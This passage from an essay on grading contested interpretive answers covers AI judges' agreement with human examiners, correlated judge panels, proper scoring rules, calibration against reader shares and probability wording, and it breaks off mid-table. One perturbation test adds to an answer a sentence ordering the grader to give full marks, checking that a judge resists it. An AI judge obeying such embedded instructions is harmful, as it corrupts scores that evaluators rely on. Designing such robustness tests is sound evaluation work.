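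The researchers studied three judges most closely: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Over all 15 answers, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 for these judges and 0.36 for the examiners. Without the three contested answers, it was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners, so almost the whole difference in consistency came from a single gap in the rules.

None of the 26 judges graded the contested answers as A did. On average, 22 gave them at least 5 points, three gave between 3 and 5, and only GPT-5.4 Nano gave less, at 2.33. Nano gave two of the answers 1 and 0.5 points but the third 5.5, and its scores over all 15 answers correlated only weakly with A's (0.22). The pattern held across developers, model sizes and prices. Skill at law also made no visible difference. Claude 4.6 Opus earned 20 of 30 points as a candidate and Grok 4.1 Fast only 8, but as judges they gave the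 contested answers similar averages, 6.0 and 6.5.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues conclude that the judges converged on the majority reading, which slightly overstates what the scores show. Their cut-off of 5 points is one point below the lowest score that B or C gave, and only 16 of the 26 judges averaged between 6 and 8. On the answer that the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, the three main judges gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5 and called the reasoning "acceptable". They filled the gap in a third way, deducting some points for the omission but not nearly all of them. Averages can also suggest a compromise that a judge never made. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 4.83 on the contested answers, but it gave each of the 15 either 3.5 or 7.5.

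The evidence for a minority reading is thin, because it consists of one examiner's scores on three answers to one question. If one examiner in three dissents, the share of all examiners who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 91 percent. B wrote the model answer for this question but still thought the omission minor. A also gave the lowest score to the other two answers to this question, so some of the gap may be due to A's severity. Severity is unlikely to explain all of it, because A scored the contested answers four to seven points below the other examiners but averaged less than a point below them on the remaining twelve answers. The 95 percent interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71, so the exact figure of 0.36 deserves little weight.

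Nagl also points out that the examiners disagreed about how to grade the same answer, and that no candidate had argued for an unusual solution. The study therefore doesn't show that AI judges would mark down a careful argument for reading B of the payment messages.

### Choosing a judge by its agreement with a panel

Evaluators often try several judges and keep the one that agrees best with a human panel. On the answer that the examiners scored 1, 7 and 8, the panel's average is 5.33. A judge that gave 1, as A did, would miss this average by 4.33 points, and one that gave 7, as B did, would miss it by 1.67. A judge that gave 5.5 would miss it by only 0.17, although the closest score from any examiner was 7. If the evaluator used the majority's verdict instead of the average, the judge that grades like B would do best, and the one that grades like A would again be rejected.

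The payment question would produce the same result. Suppose the six readers who favour A fail Answer 4, the careful argument for B, because of its conclusion, while the other four pass it. A judge that fails every argument for B would then match the majority best.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues attribute their result to this kind of selection. That can't be the whole explanation, because they didn't choose their 26 judges based on how closely they agreed with the examiners. Something the models have in common must account for the missing reading. Selection does explain why an evaluator who found a judge that graded like A would probably discard it.

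### Why adding judges may not help

A larger and more varied panel of judges may still not include the missing reading if the judges tend to grade alike. If a third of all possible judges graded like A, and the judges were independent, the chance that none of 26 would grade like A is (2/3)^26, or about 1 in 38,000. If the 26 were equivalent to only two independent judges, the chance would be (2/3)², or 44 percent.

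Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent AI judges are, using a panel of nine models from seven developers. In two of the three datasets, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each dataset, a third each from items on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

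The main measure comes from survey statistics. If k judges vote and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

If their errors were uncorrelated, nine judges would count as nine independent votes. In the first dataset φ was 0.391, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. Five judges already counted as 1.96 votes, so the last four added only 0.22. Adding more similar judges can't raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

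The panel's majority vote was correct on 72.0 percent of these items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same verdict, it was wrong about 9 percent of the time.

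In the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent. This comparison favors the single judge, because Kohli could identify the best one only after seeing the results. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or estimating each judge's typical errors, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and one whose judges were independent. The panel also had about two effective votes when the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

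An "error" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 people. On an item that divides people 55 to 45, a judge that sides with the 45 counts as wrong. Some of the correlation may therefore come from models that share a defensible minority reading. That would still be a problem for an evaluator who wants a panel of judges to reflect how human readers differ, since the models would disagree with the majority on the same items.

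A majority vote would usually discard a minority reading even with independent judges. Suppose each judge has a 30 percent chance of favouring reading B, its share among the ten human readers. Three such judges would produce a majority for B about 22 percent of the time, and nine only about 10 percent of the time. An evaluator who wants to know whether a question is contested has to look at the separate verdicts. Nine identical verdicts from similar models are closer to two independent opinions than to nine.

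### Predicting researchers' preferences

AI judges can also do badly where experts have clear preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels on 60 percent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for human researchers.

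Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in the field, scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark only if one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimated the human figure by comparing these labels with scores from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

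The other models scored as low as 41 percent. In 95 percent of cases, a model that guessed on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent, so even Fable 5 was only narrowly above chance.

Two of the models' faults matter for any judge. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

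The benchmark leaves out most contested cases by design, so it can't show how models handle rival readings. The labels may also reflect little thought. A reader of the forum post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to read about 15 proposals, or about six minutes each, before the discussions began. A model that fails to predict quick judgements might be better at predicting careful ones. Still, the gap between these results and the high correlations on US law exams is a reason to test a judge on the kind of work it will grade.

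### Human grades for the test

The evaluator should choose questions whose reference sets contain at least two readings, and add some uncontested questions for comparison. Supporters of each reading then grade the answers without seeing one another's grades or the judge's. Nagl recommends tuning the judge on different exam tasks from those used in the final test, and repeating the test whenever the model changes. One study that Nagl cites found that model updates shifted a judge's severity by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

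Discussion between graders can correct mistakes, but it also makes their grades less independent. In the *TASTE* project, misreadings caused 17 percent of the disagreements between researchers, while 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Discussion alone did not increase researchers' agreement with colleagues outside their pair, which was 53 percent before and 49 percent after. It rose to 68 percent only for judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence. An evaluator can allow discussion, but should keep the first grades and check the revised ones against people who didn't take part.

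Nagl also recommends comparing the judge's agreement with the agreement among the humans, for instance with the *alternative annotator test*, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed in 2025. It tests whether the judge could replace one of the human graders. The evaluator sets one grader aside, say Ruth, and counts two things: how often the judge's grade is at least as close to the remaining graders' grades as Ruth's is, and how often Ruth's is at least as close as the judge's. The judge wins against Ruth if the data show, beyond what chance would explain, that

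judge's share > Ruth's share − ε

The judge costs less than Ruth, so the allowance ε lets it do slightly worse than she does. The evaluator repeats the comparison with each grader set aside in turn, and the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Passing is easier when the human graders disagree with one another. The judge in LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed against three experts whose own agreement was a weighted kappa of only 0.49. On contested answers, the test can even favour a grade that nobody would give. The Thai answer with scores of 1, 7 and 8 is an example. Claude 4.6 Opus gave it 5.5, and the distances below are the root of the average squared difference from the other two examiners:

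| Examiner set aside | Other two scores | Examiner's distance | Claude's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 point) | 7 and 8 | 6.5 | 2.1 |
| B (7 points) | 1 and 8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| C (8 points) | 1 and 7 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Claude's score is closer to any two examiners' scores than the third examiner's is, because a middling score limits the distance from the others, whichever reading they hold. One answer can't decide the test, but giving middling scores would improve a judge's result on a collection with many contested answers. Evaluators should therefore report the result for contested questions separately and check whether the judge's grades on them match those of any actual group of readers.

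### Repeated runs and altered answers

A judge may grade the same answer differently when run again. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ran their three main judges three more times with the setting that should minimise randomness. Agreement between runs was almost perfect for Claude, with an alpha of 0.998, but lower for Gemini (0.945) and GPT-5.4 Pro (0.877). A consistent judge can still be biased against B. Nagl suggests also varying the rubric version and the judge model to measure how much each affects the variation in scores. If the judge compares answers, the evaluator should run each pair in both orders.

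Repeated runs are also necessary for interpreting the next test, in which the evaluator changes one thing about an answer and predicts the effect. If a judge's scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of

s × √(2/n)

If s is one point and each version has ten runs, this is about 0.45 points, so a real change of one point would usually be visible.

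Nagl proposes deciding in advance how much the judge's score may change for each altered answer. The reasoning rubric for the payment question makes such predictions possible. Under that rubric, Answer 4 scored ten points and Answer 1, which argued confidently for A, scored four.

| Answer | Change | Score before | Expected score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Replace the argument for B with an equally careful one for A | 10 | 10 |
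| 4 | Delete both arguments based on "in principle" | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | Add two paragraphs on why companies need approval procedures | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | Add "arguably" and "some may disagree", without reasons | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Add the same phrases, keeping all reasons and the conclusion | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | Hedge until no conclusion remains | 10 | 9 |
| 4 | Add a claim that legal refused | 10 | Fail |
| 1 | Add a sentence ordering the grader to give full marks | 4 | 4 |

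The first change tests whether the judge grades the argument or its conclusion. The new version supports A, while Answer 4 supported B. It treats "go ahead" as a conditional instruction and "no objection" as meeting the condition. It includes the concession that "in principle" is odd if legal had no reservations, and the response that a department with an open point would have named it. Both answers meet all five criteria, so if the judge gives the new version ten points and Answer 4 eight, it may be deducting two points for supporting B.

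The judge may also have scored one argument higher because it is better written. To reduce that risk, readers who favour A and readers who favour B should both score the two versions, and the evaluator should keep the pair only if each group rates them about equally. The average difference in the judge's scores over many such pairs, on different questions, then estimates how much the judge penalises minority readings. Unlike a comparison with human grades, this test works even if no one on the panel holds the minority reading, but it can only cover readings in the reference set.

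Deleting the arguments based on "in principle" removes the decisive reason from Answer 4, leaving no argument between the conditional instruction and the claim that the condition was unmet. The answer loses three points for the missing argument about legal's reply, two for no longer explaining why B holds despite the evidence against it, and one because the conclusion no longer follows. It keeps four points for discussing the manager's wording and noting that legal named no open point. A judge that still gives it eight or nine is probably rewarding the conclusion or the tone.

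The test should add padding to Answer 1 because a judge can't raise a score that is already ten. Hedges that might earn undeserved credit belong there too. For example, "Some may disagree" gives no evidence against reading A, so it shouldn't earn the two points for the best evidence on the other side. Adding hedges to Answer 4 tests whether the judge marks down a complete argument for sounding unsure. Hedging should lower the score only if it removes the conclusion, and only by the one point given for reaching it. These predictions would change if the rubric scored stated probabilities.

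These changes all keep the rubric fixed, so they don't test how a judge handles gaps like the one in the Thai regulation. To test that, the evaluator can have the judge grade an answer that paraphrases "in principle" without quoting it, using two versions of the rubric. One version gives an answer without the quotation none of the three points for legal's reply, and the other deducts only one, so the scores should differ by two points. Akarajaradwong and colleagues didn't try this with their examiners' two readings, but their judges clearly used the regulation, since alpha fell from 0.77 to 0.57 when the researchers withheld it. If a judge follows both versions, the evaluator can close the gap by adding a rule to the rubric. If its scores barely change, a clearer rubric won't help, and human graders should handle the answers that fall into the gap.

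## Scoring stated uncertainty

The rubrics and judge tests described so far grade Answer 2's reasons but not its percentages, which are 60 for reading A, 30 for B and 10 for C. An auditor deciding whether to reopen the payment may rely on those figures more than on the argument. A grader can't score them without knowing what they are percentages of, which Answer 2 doesn't specify.

### What "60 percent" refers to

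A model's probability can express its confidence that an answer is right, or the proportion of people who would give that answer. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (2024) separates the two and points out that equal probabilities are therefore hard to interpret. Answer 3 could mean that all four readings are plausible, or that the model has no idea and nobody should trust it. Interpretive questions allow at least four meanings:

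| What the 60 percent is about | Example | What a grader can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden fact | The manager meant to authorise the payment | A later document or statement, if one turns up |
| A future ruling | The company's disciplinary board will find that the manager authorised it | The ruling |
| Reader shares | Six in ten qualified readers favour A | The answers of a panel |
| Strength of the evidence | The messages support A fairly well | Only the reasons given |

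These figures can differ without contradiction. For example, a model might estimate that 60 percent of readers would favour A, while assigning an 80 percent chance that the manager meant to authorise the payment and a 30 percent chance that a strict board would agree.

*Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent's 1964 essay for US intelligence analysts, describes a similar difference between judgements. An analyst who sees only military aircraft in a photograph of an airfield may conclude that the airfield is almost certainly military. Somebody knows whether that is true, but nobody may know whether the country will lengthen the runway, because its leaders haven't decided. The manager's intention is like the purpose of the airfield, and a ruling the board has not yet discussed is like the decision about the runway.

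An evaluator can score probabilities about hidden facts by using old files in which a later document settled the matter, and withholding that document from the model. Such files may be atypical, since people often explain what they meant only after something has gone wrong. For future rulings, the evaluator has to wait, and a single ruling is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. A 60 percent forecast that the board would find a payment authorised was not necessarily bad if the board finds it unauthorised. Over many cases, about 60 percent of the rulings given that forecast should go the predicted way. This agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies or shares they refer to is called *calibration*.

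The most practical way to score stated uncertainty is to treat it as a prediction of the share of readers who favor each interpretation, because an evaluator can measure that share now. A probability that describes the strength of the evidence can't be scored against an outcome, so a grader can only judge whether the reasons given support it.

The question should therefore state what the percentages refer to. The auditor could ask for the percentage of experienced auditors, payment clerks and company lawyers who would favour each reading after studying both messages. If the question doesn't specify this, the rubric can give a point to an answer that explains what its figures refer to. A grader should leave unexplained figures unscored, because deciding what they refer to after seeing the answers would in effect be choosing which answer scores best.

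The wording must also distinguish favouring a reading from accepting it. On the form described earlier, six of the ten readers favoured A, but nine might accept it. The shares for favourite readings add up to 100 percent, but acceptance rates of 90, 70 and 40 percent do not, so a forecast of acceptance needs a separate probability for each reading. Readings that can both be true, like the two readings of Blixen's story, also need separate probabilities.

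Evaluators can't easily avoid the problems of scoring stated uncertainty by measuring a model's confidence from outside, for example by checking how consistently it answers. A model that chooses the same interpretation every time looks certain, however much readers disagree. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models can settle on an arbitrary interpretation of an ambiguous question and answer with apparent confidence. Their measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong. For some models, asking them to state their uncertainty detected the ambiguity better.

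### Proper scoring rules

Suppose the question asks for reader shares. A tempting way to score a forecast is to pick a reader at random and award points equal to the probability stated for the reading that person favours. If a model believes that 60 percent of readers favour A and 40 percent favour B, and states probability p for A, it can expect

0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

This is highest when p is 1, so the model does best by claiming certainty it doesn't have. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster does best by stating the probabilities they believe.

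The *Brier score* is a proper rule that measures loss, so lower is better:

loss = sum over readings of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for the reading that turned out to be the right target and 0 for the others. With two readings, a forecaster who believes the probability of A is q but states p expects to lose

2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q)

Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q. Exaggerating and understating both make it larger.

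For the payment question, Answer 1 counts as giving A 100 percent:

| Target | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority label, or a reader who favours A | 0 | 0.26 | 0.75 |
| A reader who favours B | 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| A reader who favours C | 2 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| A reader drawn at random from the ten | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

Answer 2's loss against the majority label is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The last row is the average loss weighted by the reader shares, which for Answer 2 is 0.6 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.86 + 0.1 × 1.26 = 0.54.

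Answer 1, which is certain of A, scores better against the majority label, but Answer 2, which gives A 60 percent, scores better on average against a reader drawn at random. The Brier score is proper in both cases, but it rewards forecasts of different things. If the question had been which reading most of the ten readers favour, certainty about A would have been justified and 60 percent would have been too low. As a forecast of what one reader will think, certainty about A is badly wrong four times in ten.

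Answer 2 matches the shares exactly and still loses 0.54, because no single forecast can suit readers who disagree. In general,

average loss = sum of (stated probability − share)² + (1 − sum of share²)

The second part is 0.54 for every answer to this question. Without it, the losses for the three answers are 0.26, 0 and 0.21. An evaluator comparing results across questions should subtract this part, because otherwise models will look worse on contested questions regardless of the uncertainty they state.

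Answer 3 also beats Answer 1 when scored against reader shares, although it gives a quarter of its probability to D, a refusal that never happened. The Brier score penalises probability placed on D about as much as probability misplaced among A, B and C. An evaluator who considers D the worse mistake has to add a penalty for it in the rubric.

The *logarithmic score*, another proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability stated for the outcome. This loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. One reader who favours B would give Answer 1 an infinite loss, which may seem right because Answer 1 rules out a defensible reading. But one careless reader who ticked D would also give Answer 2 an infinite loss. The Brier loss is safer with small panels because it never exceeds 2.

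Small panels also make good forecasts look slightly wrong. If the true shares are 60, 30 and 10 percent, an answer that states them exactly will differ from the shares in a panel of ten by a squared distance of 0.054 on average, so a gap of that size is not evidence of a bad forecast.

### Calibration to a majority label

Many published calibration tests use the majority label as the target. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes no sense on questions that divide people. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It groups answers by the probability that the model gave its top choice, then compares each group's average probability with the proportion of its top choices that were correct:

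ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of answers) × |proportion correct − average probability|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the labels for each question are split 60, 30 and 10 percent, and the model assigns exactly those probabilities. Its top choice always matches the majority label, so it is scored as correct on all 100 questions with a confidence of only 60 percent, which gives a calibration error of 0.40. To reduce that error to zero, the model would have to assign 100 percent to its top choice, as Answer 1 does.

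Baan and colleagues showed this problem using about 1,500 pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labelled each pair for whether one sentence follows from the other, as in Kohli's test of AI judges. A predictor that gave each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task, scored 0.14, so it appeared better calibrated than the predictor that matched the human responses exactly.

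*Temperature scaling*, a standard correction, then reduced RoBERTa's ECE to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. The correction left fewer forecasts very far from the shares, but also fewer that were almost exactly right. These sentence pairs had been selected because earlier raters disagreed about them, so the gap would be smaller on an ordinary test set.

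The distance in this study is half the sum of the absolute differences between the stated probabilities and the shares. On the payment question it is 0 for Answer 2 and 0.4 for both Answer 1 and Answer 3, so it can't distinguish between those two. It is also reliable only when the evaluator compares a forecast with all the shares at once. If the evaluator instead measured the distance to each reader's choice and averaged the results, Answers 1, 2 and 3 would score 0.40, 0.54 and 0.75, and Answer 1 would again have the best score.

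*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why a correction fitted to majority labels leaves a model too confident. Temperature scaling, one such correction, divides a model's internal scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. The developer chooses the T that makes the labels in a separate set of examples most probable.

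Imagine a group of examples on which 70 percent of people choose the first label and 30 percent the second, while the model gives the first label 80 percent. If the developer fits T to the majority labels, the fit keeps improving as the model's probability for the first label rises towards 100 percent, which pulls T down. If the developer fits T to the full shares instead, the best probability is 70 percent, which pulls T up. Clearer examples also influence T, but it will still be lower with majority labels than with shares. This argument assumes that the model already gives the majority label more than its share. Under some further assumptions, Tao and colleagues also show that the remaining error grows with disagreement.

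The first test used artificial data with two clear groups of points and one ambiguous group whose labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels set the temperature T to 0.62. Calibration error fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent against majority labels, but rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent against labels drawn according to those shares. Two other standard corrections produced almost the same result. A developer who checked only the majority labels would have thought the model had improved.

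The researchers then tested two models on each of four datasets: everyday images, sentence pairs, and two collections of skin images. Here the standard correction, temperature scaling on majority labels, did reduce the error against labels drawn from the shares in all eight cases, but much of the error remained. For RoBERTa on sentence pairs, the error fell from 27.8 to 10.6 percent, while the same one-number correction fitted to the shares reduced it to 3.2 percent. Across the eight cases, a more flexible correction fitted to the shares had an error 55 to 87 percent lower than temperature scaling on majority labels.

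Choosing T using one label per example, drawn at random from that example's ratings, worked nearly as well as using the full shares. The error differed by at most 0.6 percentage points. An evaluator with a limited budget could therefore learn whether a model is generally too confident by asking one reader about each of many questions. This method wouldn't reveal which questions are contested, and it fails if only the majority label was kept for each question.

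The evidence from the skin images is weaker, because the researchers generated the disagreements from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one disease with another. Two images of the same disease therefore had the same expected disagreement, however clear or blurred they were. More importantly, both studies tested classifiers, which assign probabilities to a fixed list of three to ten labels. A model that writes an analysis of the payment has to find the readings before it can assign them percentages. The arithmetic about targets still applies to those percentages, but we shouldn't expect the same gains.

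### Predicting opinion instead of weighing evidence

Scoring a model's stated confidence against the share of readers who choose each interpretation could reward the wrong skill. The model might learn how auditors, clerks and lawyers usually vote, and forecast their split without weighing the evidence. It would also earn credit for predicting their mistakes. If seven in ten students hear jealousy in Othello's "excellent wretch", the best forecast of their opinions is 70 percent, even though that reading is wrong.

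The best reply is to treat the forecast as a separate claim about readers and to grade the argument with the rubric. A model can predict that six in ten readers favour A and then argue for B. Arguing for B doesn't lower the forecast's score, and a careful argument can still get full marks, as Answer 4 did. It would be a mistake to treat the 60 percent as a measure of how well the evidence supports A.

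Opinion also depends on evidence more than the objection suggests, because careful readers change their minds when the evidence changes. An evaluator can use this to test a model. One panel reads the two payment messages. A second panel of similar people also reads old emails in which the legal department wrote "in principle" whenever it had reservations. If the second panel splits three for A, six for B and one for C, a model that weighs the evidence should shift its forecast toward B, while one that relies only on how such people usually vote would still forecast 60% for A, 30% for B and 10% for C.

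It also helps to compare a model's score with a baseline that states the same probabilities for every question. Suppose a test has two questions with two readings each, and readers split 90 to 10 on one and 50 to 50 on the other. A model that always states 70% for the more popular reading and 30% for the other has a squared distance of 0.08 from the readers' shares on both questions. A model has to average less than 0.08 before its score shows any ability to tell a contested question from a fairly clear one.

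Scoring a model on its forecast of readers' opinions is hardest to defend when the model notices something that every reader missed. Its forecast could still be correct, but the auditor would learn little about the evidence from the predicted share of readers holding each opinion. The evaluator can show the new point to the panel and ask them to vote again. If many of them change their minds, the second vote is a better target for later forecasts.

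### Confidence thresholds

For factual questions, there is a way to reward honest uncertainty without asking for a probability. Under ordinary grading, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model that is only 10 percent sure gains 0.1 points on average by guessing, so it should always guess. An evaluator can change this by printing a confidence threshold t in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer will cost t/(1 − t) points. If its confidence is p, it expects to earn

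p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50 percent makes a mistake cost one point, 75 percent makes it cost three, and 90 percent makes it cost nine. The instructions have to include the threshold, because a model that doesn't know the penalty can't decide whether to answer.

This rule works well for what time legal's reply reached the manager but badly for whether the manager authorised the payment, because it needs every answer to be right or wrong. With a threshold of 75 percent and A as the only correct answer, a careful argument for B loses three points, the same as an argument for D. If all the admitted readings count as correct, A, B and C each earn a point, and a model that picks one of them gets no extra credit for mentioning the others.

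Using a random reader as the target doesn't solve the problem. If a model estimates that 60 percent of readers favour A, it would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering A, so it should reply "I don't know". That reply leaves out information the model has and the auditor could use, including how qualified readers split (about six, three and one) and which words divide them.

Withholding an answer can still make sense when a model is poor at predicting the split. In *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024), a classifier gave no label when its probabilities were far from an estimate of how people would divide. This rule beat the comparison methods on sentence pairs and was competitive with them on hate speech. But on its own, it lets a model give a single label on a contested question if its probabilities match the readers' split. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* also tests a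 version that accounts for the model's own uncertainty. For the payment question, a large gap between a model's forecast and the panel's shares would be a reason to send its answer to a human grader.

Evaluators can combine the two approaches by applying thresholds to the factual parts of a question and a Brier score to the stated reader shares.

### Probability words

Many answers express uncertainty in words such as "probably" or "possibly", which people can interpret very differently. A 1951 intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but the official who asked him about it had understood something much lower. The colleagues who had agreed on the wording gave Kent figures ranging from about 20 to 80 percent.

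US intelligence agencies now have a common scale, in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, sets it out in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015):

| Probability | Terms |
|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance, remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely, highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely, improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance, roughly even odds |
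| 55–80% | likely, probable |
| 80–95% | very likely, highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, nearly certain |

A scale of this kind does little good if readers don't see it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 924 members of the public what numbers the writers of US intelligence reports meant by phrases such as "very unlikely". They measured how much each person's range overlapped with the official one. For example, if someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent and the official range was 5 to 20 percent, the overlap would be 53 percent, because the ranges share ten of the 19 percentage points they cover together. The average overlap was 32 percent when people saw only the words and 66 percent when the range followed in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared under the mouse pointer, made no clear difference.

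Some words for uncertainty are much vaguer than others. In a CIA survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, people largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not "possible" or "might". The policy officers, who read the reports, consistently assigned lower probabilities than the analysts. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anywhere from 17 to 89 percent, and they read the same term as more likely when it describes a common or severe event. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they couldn't estimate the odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious". A grader can follow him by giving no credit for "possible" or "may" as a statement of how uncertain something is.

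AI judges interpret some of these words differently than people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but their average for "possible" was about 51 percent, compared with 37 percent for people. Most models also gave "unlikely" a higher probability than people do. The models saw each expression without a sentence around it, so a judge reading a whole answer may behave differently. Putting the conversion table in the rubric is an easy precaution.

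Models may also use the words differently when they write them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions and used them to convert models' wording into probabilities. These probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight tests, but did worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. Fitting separate numbers to each model's record of right and wrong answers gave better predictions, which helps a developer who wants to know when a model is likely to be wrong. A grader should still use the human meanings, because the auditor who reads "very likely" won't have a conversion table for that model.

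Applying the ICD 203 terms to reader shares can mislead. In Answer 2, A would become "likely", B "unlikely" and C "very unlikely". "B is unlikely" sounds like a reason to ignore B, although three in ten qualified readers hold it. "About three in ten qualified readers would favour B" is clearer and also shows the auditor what the figure refers to.

Graders shouldn't enforce the bands too strictly either. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has worked on thousands of intelligence assessments reports that very few used the scale, and considers its divisions too fine for forecasts of human behaviour. They are also too fine for a panel of ten, where the margin of error around a 60 percent result runs from "unlikely" to "very likely". A grader can use that result to reject "almost certain", but not to insist on "likely" over "roughly even".

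### Grading a hedge

ICD 203 also distinguishes how likely something is from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgement, and forbids stating both in one sentence. For the payment, an analyst might write that the manager probably meant to authorise it, then, in a second sentence, that confidence is low because the file contains only two messages. The distinction is useful, but the label "low confidence" has not worked well. According to a research paper by the US National Intelligence University, ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels, agencies used different criteria for them, and the levels confused readers. Graders should give credit for the explanation about the two messages, whatever label comes with it.

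A good hedge makes clear which claim is in doubt, how much, and why. Five possible sentences about the payment show the difference:

| Sentence | Assessment |
|---|---|
| "This is a complex matter and other views are possible." | Identifies no doubtful claim |
| "Legal may have written 'no objection in principle'." | Casts doubt on something the file settles |
| "The manager probably authorised the payment." | Right claim and a usable degree, but no reason |
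| "The manager probably authorised the payment, though 'in principle' may mean that legal still had details to check." | Adds the reason for doubt |
| The same sentence, followed by "Earlier replies from the department could settle this." | Also identifies evidence that would change the conclusion |

A judge can check where the hedges fall by first dividing the answer into separate claims. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses an AI judge to split a response into assertions, rate how decisively the model makes each one, and compare each with the model's other responses to the same question. This shows whether the wording matches the model's consistency, but not whether the claim warrants a hedge, because a model that chooses the same interpretation in every response would have no reason to express doubt about it.

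For interpretive answers, it is better to compare the hedges with the reference set. An answer needs to hedge only the claims on which the admitted readings differ. All three defensible readings of the payment messages include the claim that legal stated no objection, so an answer should state it plainly. Nine of the ten readers take the manager's message as a conditional instruction, so a slight hedge is enough for that claim. Of those nine, six think that legal's reply met the condition and three think it didn't. The answer should therefore express the most doubt about whether the condition was met. If it only has a single "probably" at the start, the auditor can't tell which claim is most in doubt.

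The rubric could give one point each for identifying the disputed claim, stating a degree of doubt and giving the reason, and deduct one for casting doubt on a settled fact. It should not reward the number of hedges, because a model could then gain points by qualifying every sentence. An answer should also not substitute a hedge for a conclusion when the question requires one. ODNI tells analysts in its standards not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

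## Scoring balance between readings

An answer can hedge in the right places and still treat a reading unfairly. It might say that the manager "probably" authorised the payment, hedging because the file contains little evidence, but leave out the view, held by three in ten qualified readers, that legal's condition had not been met. To catch this, a grader has to check which readings the answer includes, how much weight it gives each one, and how well it argues for them.

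### Coverage, validity and weight

*Coverage* is the share of the defensible readings that an answer includes. *Validity* is the share of the answer's readings that are defensible:

coverage = defensible readings in the answer / all defensible readings

validity = defensible readings in the answer / all readings in the answer

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) pairs the two because a system could otherwise look more balanced just by listing more views, including unsupported ones.

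The weight an answer gives each reading needs a separate score. The distance from the last section works here too. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the answer's weights and the shares of readers who hold each reading. The last two rows of this table are new examples.

| Answer | Coverage | Validity | Distance from reader shares |
|---|---|---|---|
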